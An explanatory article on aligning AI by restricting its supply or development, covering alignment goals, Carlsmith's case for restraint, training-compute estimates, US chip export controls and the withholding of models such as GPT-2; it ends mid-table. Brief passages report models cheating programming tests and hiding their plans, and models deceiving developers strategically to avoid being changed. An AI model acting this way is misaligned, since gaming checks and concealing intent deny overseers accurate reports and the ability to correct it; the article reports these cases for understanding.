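# Aligning advanced AI with human values by restricting its supply or its development

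## What alignment is, and how restricting AI is meant to serve it

Alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues the goals and respects the values that its developers and society intend. The word also refers to the field of research that tries to improve alignment. A misaligned system can be very competent at pursuing something nobody wanted. Most alignment research concerns what data to train a model on, which behaviour to reward and how to check the resulting model.

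Another group of proposals restricts AI itself instead of changing how it is trained. Governments limit who can buy the chips that AI runs on. Companies keep some of their strongest models from the public. Campaigners, some lawmakers and a fair number of AI researchers want the development of more capable systems to slow down, or to stop until someone can show that it is safe. It is not obvious how any of these restrictions could make an AI system respect human values, and the connection is at best indirect.

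### Whose values

Alignment is partly engineering and partly ethics. Engineers need a method that reliably gives a system a chosen goal, and somebody has to choose the goal. The training method may already favour some values over others, which would make it hard to solve the engineering first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories that maximise something, such as total happiness. It suits theories of rights much less well, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do.

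Even when one person directs one system, "human values" can mean several things. The system could follow instructions to the letter, but almost nobody in the field wants this, because getting exactly what one asks for can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas. It could follow the intention behind the instructions. That is better, but people intend foolish and harmful things, and a fast-acting system will meet situations its user had no intentions about. It could infer preferences from behaviour, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices, and behaviour reveals little about what people want in emergencies, which they rarely face. People also choose things that hurt them, and those who have been deprived all their lives often learn to want little, so a system that serves observed preferences can entrench that deprivation.

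One fix is to serve the preferences a person would have if rational and well informed, but such a person can still want to hurt someone. Another is to serve people's real interests, such as health, security and education. People disagree less about these than about most moral questions, but theft can be in a person's interest. This approach also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether animals and people not yet born count. The remaining option is for the system to follow moral principles, doing what it ought to do by a standard that some person or society holds. Principles can include the other targets (for example, follow the user's intentions unless someone else would be harmed), which is a large part of their appeal.

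The next dispute is over which principles to use and who should pick them. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and would probably still disagree even if a philosopher found the true theory, so building one doctrine into a powerful technology means imposing it on people who don't share it. Much of the philosophical work is therefore about finding a fair way to choose. One option is to use principles that people with different outlooks could each accept for their own reasons, with human rights as the usual example. Another is to use the principles people would pick if they didn't know their own place in society, and a third is to hold some form of vote.

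Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree, and OpenAI uses a mixture of approaches. It publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that its models should follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal independently, even when some people would dislike the result. A company that trained models to obey or refuse according to its own idea of the social good would, OpenAI wrote, be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By October the emphasis had moved some way towards principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*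 (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the work within what remains. In practice, the values that "developers and society intend" are largely ones that a company wrote down.

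### How developers train behaviour, and how it goes wrong

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pretrained model had a rich understanding of language but did not yet follow instructions or behave as people expect an assistant to. Meta then trained it in several rounds on human feedback. In each round, the model learned to imitate good example answers. Meta also showed people pairs of answers, recorded which one they preferred, and adjusted the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Safety training also took place at this stage.

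Feedback of this kind leaves the values implicit in the raters' judgments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted something that people could read and argue with. An early post, *Claude's Constitution*, described Constitutional AI, which trains a model on explicit written principles. The company considered this method imperfect, but it made a model's values easier to understand and adjust. In January 2026 Anthropic gave the same title to a new document. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of it, describe it as the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, with a crucial role in training. Its preface concedes that training models is difficult.

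Much of the difficulty comes from proxies. Developers cannot specify everything they care about, so they train a system on something they can measure, such as raters' approval or a test score, and the system may find a way to raise the measure without doing the job. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by going round in circles without ever finishing the race. Some OpenAI models, given programming tasks with automatic tests, wrote out plans to cheat the tests. When the company penalised such plans, many of the models kept cheating and learned to hide their planning.

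Poor generalisation is a separate problem that can arise even when the training signal is right. Training covers a finite range of situations, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour within that range. A model that has learned to be honest and a model that has learned to please its raters behave alike as long as the raters can spot every falsehood. They behave differently on work that people cannot easily check, which is increasingly the work that people want AI to do. Testing before release catches some of these failures, but it is less reliable when models deceive people strategically. Experiments in 2024 found that some leading models occasionally did this, either to reach a goal or to keep developers from changing them.

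### Two strategies that teach an AI nothing

Restricting supply means limiting who can obtain powerful AI models, or the chips and computing time needed to build and run them. Examples include export controls on chips and a company's decision to withhold a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Restricting development means limiting whether, how fast or on what conditions anyone may build more capable AI. This covers pauses in training, as well as laws and company policies that require evidence of safety before the next step.

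Restricting the supply or development of AI does not give a model any values. An export licence does not change a model's weights, and a model left unused for six months is as aligned at the end as it was at the start. If restriction helps alignment, it does so through what people do while it is in force.

A useful way to see where it fits comes from Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and one of the two writers of Claude's constitution named above, works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He divides what a civilisation needs in order to develop advanced AI safely into three abilities:

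- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Alignment research belongs here.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step in capability involves.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith uses a simple model to relate safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave in which some surfaces carry a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand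 still until the path is clear. The model is crude, since capability has many dimensions, as Carlsmith acknowledges, but it shows how restraint depends on the other two. Without safety progress, restraint brings a developer no closer to building more powerful systems safely, and without risk evaluation, the developer can't tell when to stop.

### Four ways restriction might help

The most familiar argument for restriction is that it gives alignment research more time. If making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than building it, the most advanced systems will become too capable for people to keep safe, and the obvious remedy is to build more slowly. But delay also postpones the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that only a short delay, perhaps a few years at most, is worthwhile for people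 alive today. Carlsmith offers a rough calculation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. Suppose that safe superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would eliminate both. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points, counting only the survival of civilisation, or about 1 percentage point, counting individual lives. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. The case for delay therefore depends on how much alignment research reduces the risk in the added time.

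Restriction can also make permission to proceed depend on evidence. This evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power stations already have to meet similar requirements. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed with dangerous AI development unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards, and he prefers a series of such checkpoints to one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Developers could not postpone alignment research under this arrangement, because they would need it to get a permit for their next model. The weak point is the evidence, since an assessor may certify a system that should have failed if the model can conceal its planning from its own developer.

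A more modest aim is to keep unsafe systems from spreading, mainly by restricting supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running one copy of a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips, so authorities would struggle to find every copy in use. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Developers sometimes publish weights, and hackers or insiders can steal them. If a fault is discovered after that, it remains in every copy whose owner chooses not to fix it. Restricting supply reduces the number of places where a fault can do damage, but does not fix the fault. Some of the benefit also has little to do with alignment in the narrow sense, because a model that does exactly what its user intends can still cause harm if the user is a criminal.

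Finally, restriction may leave fewer developers to check. A regulator can inspect five companies much more easily than five hundred. A careful company does not protect people from a careless one, and Carlsmith notes that the pressure to take risks tends to grow with the number of developers, because each fears that another will gain power or market share. But having fewer developers also gives more power to those that remain, which is among Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. A handful of companies or governments would then decide which values the most capable systems get.

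All four routes weaken if rivals carry on, and many people assume that they will. They treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this is too gloomy and gives an invented example with two countries. A country that builds superintelligence alone faces a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise shapes the world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%, with an outcome somewhere in between. Rushing is the better reply to a rival that rushes, but it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk if the rival waits.

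If a country values extinction at 0, its own order at 1, its rival's order at v, and the shared outcome halfway between the two orders, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and waiting together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Rushing alone is therefore better only if the country values its rival's order below about 0.11. On these numbers, both countries rushing and both waiting are stable outcomes, and what each expects of the other matters a great deal. The numbers are only illustrative, and Carlsmith grants that a government that does not believe in the risk would rush whatever its rival did.

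He also lists ways restraint could make matters worse, such as ceding ground to authoritarian states or provoking a political backlash without improving safety. He disagrees with advocates of restraint who want safety researchers to mostly give up technical work. He argues that even someone who expects alignment to be hard should want to use the time restraint provides to learn how to do it.

### What AI is made from, and why compute is the easiest part to restrict

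Any restriction has to take hold of something. AI developers need data, algorithms (the methods and code for training) and compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. They also need skilled people to put these together. The product is the trained model, which for practical purposes means its weights. Sastry and colleagues rate each of these on four properties that would make it governable:

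| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to deny to others | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is easier to restrict than AI's other inputs because it is physical. Anyone can copy a public paper or file for free, and the United States government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. While one company is using a chip, nobody else can use it, and the chip's owner can cut off a customer. Chips can also be counted, and their specifications are published. Large numbers of them are hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more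 than 25 megawatts before cooling.

The supply chain also depends on unusually few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. A government with influence over three or four firms can therefore affect who gets the hardware.

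Restricting compute would matter little if developers could make frontier models without much of it, but so far they have not. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing about 350 million times, because larger training runs kept producing better models. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and algorithmic research is hard to monitor. Carlsmith concludes that any compute left outside a restriction becomes more potent with each year of progress, which may limit how long the restriction can last. Compute restrictions can also miss specialised models, some of which can be dangerous in a narrow field, such as a military one, while needing far less compute than a frontier model.

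### Estimating the compute behind a model

Because compute is measurable, rules can refer to it, and some laws attach duties to training runs above a stated size. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Developers rarely count these one by one. They use a standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies to fifteen models:

total training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

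N is the number of parameters (in effect, the number of weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the rough number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or 4.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for it, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports 3.14 × 10^23. Llama 3.1 405B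 therefore took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Training runs of this size are hard to conceal because they need thousands of chips and many megawatts of power for weeks. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100 chip in training, one chip would need about 3,000 years to do the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B. The 20,000-chip cluster mentioned above would need about eight weeks and would draw 25 megawatts throughout.

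In newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, nearly as many as Meta's model, but only 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its estimated compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and make Trinity Large appear to be the larger run. The formula as applied here also covers only pretraining, so it excludes the compute used for later training or for running the finished model.

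## Chip export controls: limiting the computing power other countries can buy

Since October 2022, American exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the government's default has been to refuse. In the rule that began the policy, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security objected that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations faster and monitor its own citizens. The bureau was worried about AI that does exactly what the Chinese government wants, which is close to the opposite of an alignment problem.

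The controls cover all of China, not only its armed forces. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and military research, so an exporter can rarely tell where a chip will end up. People who worry about alignment care about the controls because they also affect commercial AI developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Some of those people now rely on the controls. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recently argued for pacing the development of frontier AI. Part of his answer to the objection that China would then overtake America was that America has other ways to slow China down, and he asked for three further chip bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate but supports the same three bills, though he admits he has not read them in full. Anthropic also competes with Chinese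 developers, so it has its own interest in supporting the controls. The argument depends on the controls actually leaving Chinese developers short of computing power.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Making an AI chip involves several industries. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a factory prints the design onto silicon, layer by layer, using lithography machines that project patterns with light. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns, and the best machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China.

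Chinese factories use an older generation of machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer features, which is slow and spoils more chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is stuck on 5 to 7 nanometre manufacturing processes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. These numbers are more labels for generations of technology than real measurements, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, is already producing at 2 nanometres.

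Memory is another bottleneck. A fast processor is little use if its data arrives slowly, so chipmakers put stacks of memory right beside it. Three companies make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024 through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. Chinese companies are starting to produce their own, and much of the argument about how long the controls can last is about how fast these companies will manage it.

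Finished chips go to companies that assemble servers, then to distributors, then to data centres in dozens of countries, and anyone along the way can resell the hardware or rent it out. Inspectors cannot watch every warehouse in Southeast Asia the way they can watch one Dutch company, and most evasion happens in these later stages.

The United States can restrict some sales by foreign companies, such as the Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment can fall under American export law. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American equipment. The 2022 controls added two new versions of the rule, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Tools that contain little American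 technology are harder to restrict this way, so the United States needs its allies' cooperation to control them.

### How the rules judge a chip

A licensing officer needs some number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one. The American rules use total processing performance:

total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer from changing its score by quoting a different precision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives an example. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,800 either way, and 4,800 is the main threshold. (The legal text counts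 a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step and then doubles the total. Manufacturers' published speeds already include the doubling.)

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia later made for the Chinese market, does 148 trillion and scores 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The original rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia got around this limit by slowing the A100's connection to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing its computing speed, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the much faster H100 to make the H800. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

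The bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023 and brought in performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to join together. The revised rule has two tiers:

- A chip falls in the upper tier if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
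- It falls in the lower tier if it scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, so it meets both tests for the upper tier. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of 2.9. It falls short of the lower tier by 32 points on one test and by 0.3 on the other, and Nvidia plainly designed it to stay under the limits.

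The score also ignores memory, because it measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory matters especially for running AI on long inputs or outputs. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100, so it was rather good for running a frontier model even though it was weak for training one. The government added a limit on memory speed in 2026, when it began to consider sales of stronger chips. The approximate figures below come from the manufacturers' published speeds.

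| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | Total processing performance | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### Quotas, reversals and case-by-case sales

The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China to many other countries through which chips might pass. Most buyers there could expect approval, but a company headquartered in China could not, even if its office was in another country.

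In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world. Eighteen allies faced few limits, most other countries got quotas, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, stayed shut out. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or about 2.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The weights of open models were exempt because anyone can already download them.

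The rule never really took effect. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that overseas units of Chinese companies still needed a licence. The bureau was not enforcing the requirement for other buyers in many third countries.

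Policy on sales to China itself changed direction several times over the same period. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a licence, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars. By August the government had agreed to let sales resume in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, if the government got a 25% cut.

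A formal rule followed in January 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) sets out its terms. Chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes of memory data a second no longer face a presumption of denial, and officials judge each application separately. The AMD MI325X only just fits under both limits and Blackwell chips are far over them. Exporters have to show that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take up factory capacity that American customers need
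- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of the chips, in the United States, to confirm their performance.

None of these conditions concerns the models that the buyer will build, so a Chinese developer with an excellent safety record would face the same questions as one with no safety staff. The supply conditions are also meant to ensure that American companies get as many chips as they want, so the policy holds back some developers while helping others go faster. Anyone who supports the controls to slow AI development is relying on the American companies to slow down by choice.

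### Renting chips from abroad

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and engineers in Beijing could use them over the internet, so no controlled chip entered China.

On 19 November 2026, the American government issued a rule to stop buyers from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, says that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters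 or parents, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance across all the chips that serve those customers, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100, so at the realistic training speed used earlier for the H100, 760 H200s would need about four years to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. That is enough computing power for ordinary business use and experiments, but not for training a frontier model. An operator cannot get round the limit by splitting a customer's work across linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

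The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use after buying the chips. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or, in the government's words, "face future export restrictions". The rule also restores third-country licence requirements that had lapsed in practice, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sold there could end up in China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, but exporters must report the sales. The rule finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

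It is unclear how well this will work, because the requirement depends on what a supplier knows, and a customer can conceal its identity by buying through a company registered elsewhere.

### Three bills in Congress

Most of these changes were regulations, which one administration can issue and the next can drop. Three bills would put part of the policy into law, and a senior House Republican included all three in the text of the annual defence bill published on 8 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a better chance of passing as part of it.

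The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The administration already refuses such sales by default, but after two years of reversals the sponsors evidently want a firmer rule. Sales of the H200, which is one generation older, could apparently still be approved case by case.

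The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more of the chipmaking equipment that their companies sell to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that negotiators softened the bill. The bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. If manufacturing is what constrains Huawei, as the production figures below suggest, the MATCH Act may be the most important of the three.

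The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips carry some mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted. One option is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, cannot reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds, so it cannot pass for a chip near that server.

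The department could, however, settle for periodic audits instead of location checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reasonably objects that a data centre with advance notice of an audit can move incriminating hardware off the premises. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman also thinks that a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is moving.

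A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change of mood partly to a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. On 9 December the measures were not yet law, but the newspaper expected Congress to pass them within days.

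China's government had objected as soon as lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill. In July it attacked the plan as a danger to the world's supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). People who hope the two countries will one day agree to slow down together should probably count this resentment as a drawback of the controls, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

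### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little evidence there is.

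Colossus 1, a single American data centre, had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the middle figure of 140,000 smuggled chips is right and every chip was an H100, a whole year of smuggling supplied less computing power than that one site. But 140,000 H100s would still have been a great deal for one company. Anyone able to gather them in one place could have pretrained Llama 3.1 405B in about eight days. Smuggling on this scale does not close the gap between the two countries, but it could easily keep a lab or two near the frontier.

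A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies. Huang has long argued for looser controls, and in December lawmakers pressed him on whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China, The Business Times reported.

Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them, since it was simpler and much less risky. It is too early to tell whether losing rented chips under the November rule will slow Chinese developers' releases, because operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to these developers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

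### The gap in computing power

The largest American data centres are hard to keep up with. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites that have held the record include Microsoft's in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus. If that growth continues, a Chinese site that matched the record today would have about a tenth of the record capacity in two years, unless it expanded.

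Chinese models are months behind, but this gap cannot be inferred from the size of the largest sites, because Chinese developers also use better algorithms and imported or rented chips. The size of the largest sites also does not measure a country's total computing power.

Production figures are a better measure, and they suggest that China will stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios, Nvidia's total output would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

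Smuggled memory would make little difference. If Huawei added ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but would get only a ninth as much computing power from it. Epoch AI's estimate of 11% of Nvidia's output is based on this ratio.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reaches a similar result. It finds that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much as Nvidia. It also warns that legal sales could undo much of the controls' effect. Three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The January rule limits shipments to China to half of what American customers have received, so American customers would first have to receive six million H200s.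 Many of those customers have moved on to Blackwell, so three million looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. Even one million would be many times the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024, so licensing decisions in Washington matter at least as much as enforcement abroad.

### Do the controls strengthen China's own chip industry?

Critics of the controls have argued from the start that they would backfire. When the government asked for comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule would shut out basic American products and that foreign ones, some of them Chinese, would replace them. These critics reason that a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little incentive to use Huawei's chips and less mature software. If the company can't buy from Nvidia, they say, Huawei gains a guaranteed customer, money for research and thousands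 of engineers who learn to work around its products' faults.

In August 2025, Nvidia reported that it had sold no H20 chips in China in its latest quarter. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said around the same time that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei's cloud service has offered DeepSeek's models on its own Ascend chips since February 2025. Without the controls, more of that work might well have gone to Nvidia chips.

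But serving users is easier than training a model. Each copy of a finished model needs a modest number of chips, and a failure affects only the requests that copy is handling. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a single fault can halt all of them. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese developers can already train large models without Nvidia when they can get enough chips, which is their main difficulty.

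Huawei has enough demand for its chips, but it currently lacks memory and the equipment to make denser chips. The argument that chip controls backfire is mostly that they bring Huawei customers, which helps only if it can build the chips to sell them. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many it can build, and production projections suggest that this limit matters more for now than the added demand.

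It is also hard to say how much of China's effort to build its own chips the controls caused, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when Washington allowed the sales. A government that turns down foreign chips when it can get them would probably have supported Huawei anyway. The controls surely added urgency, and Chinese memory production might be growing more slowly without them.

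The critics have a better case over a longer period. The memory speed of Chinese chips rose by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, a rate that doubles it in a little over three years. Nvidia's B200 has almost twice the memory speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, so Huawei is only about three years behind the B200 on that measure, though Nvidia's chips will also improve. Huawei also plans to stack circuits vertically to fit more into the same area without better lithography, but the first Ascend chip made this way will not arrive until 2030.

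If export controls lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s, how much that should count against them depends on when one expects the most dangerous AI systems. Someone who expects them within three years can accept that outcome in exchange for holding China back now. It is a bigger worry for someone who expects them in fifteen years, because by then China may have its own supply of advanced chips and the United States would have lost its easiest way to restrict China's access to them.

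## Withholding powerful models from the public, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI developers can also restrict supply themselves, by keeping a finished model in-house or choosing who may use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that now looks harmless. Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Both companies worried mainly about what people would do with the models. It is less clear whether withholding a model protects anyone when the model has bad goals of its own, and by November 2026 staff at both companies were arguing about this question.

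### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3 had a year later, and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write about a page of fairly coherent text, usually after a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce spam and phishing messages, and post abusive or faked content on social media.

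So OpenAI published a much smaller version and kept back the full model's weights, along with the training code and data. It did not expect this to work for long, acknowledging that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit who did so at first, while the field discussed what to publish. In May it settled on a policy of staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before deciding on the next. It gave selected partners in AI and security early access to the two largest versions.

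| Public release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
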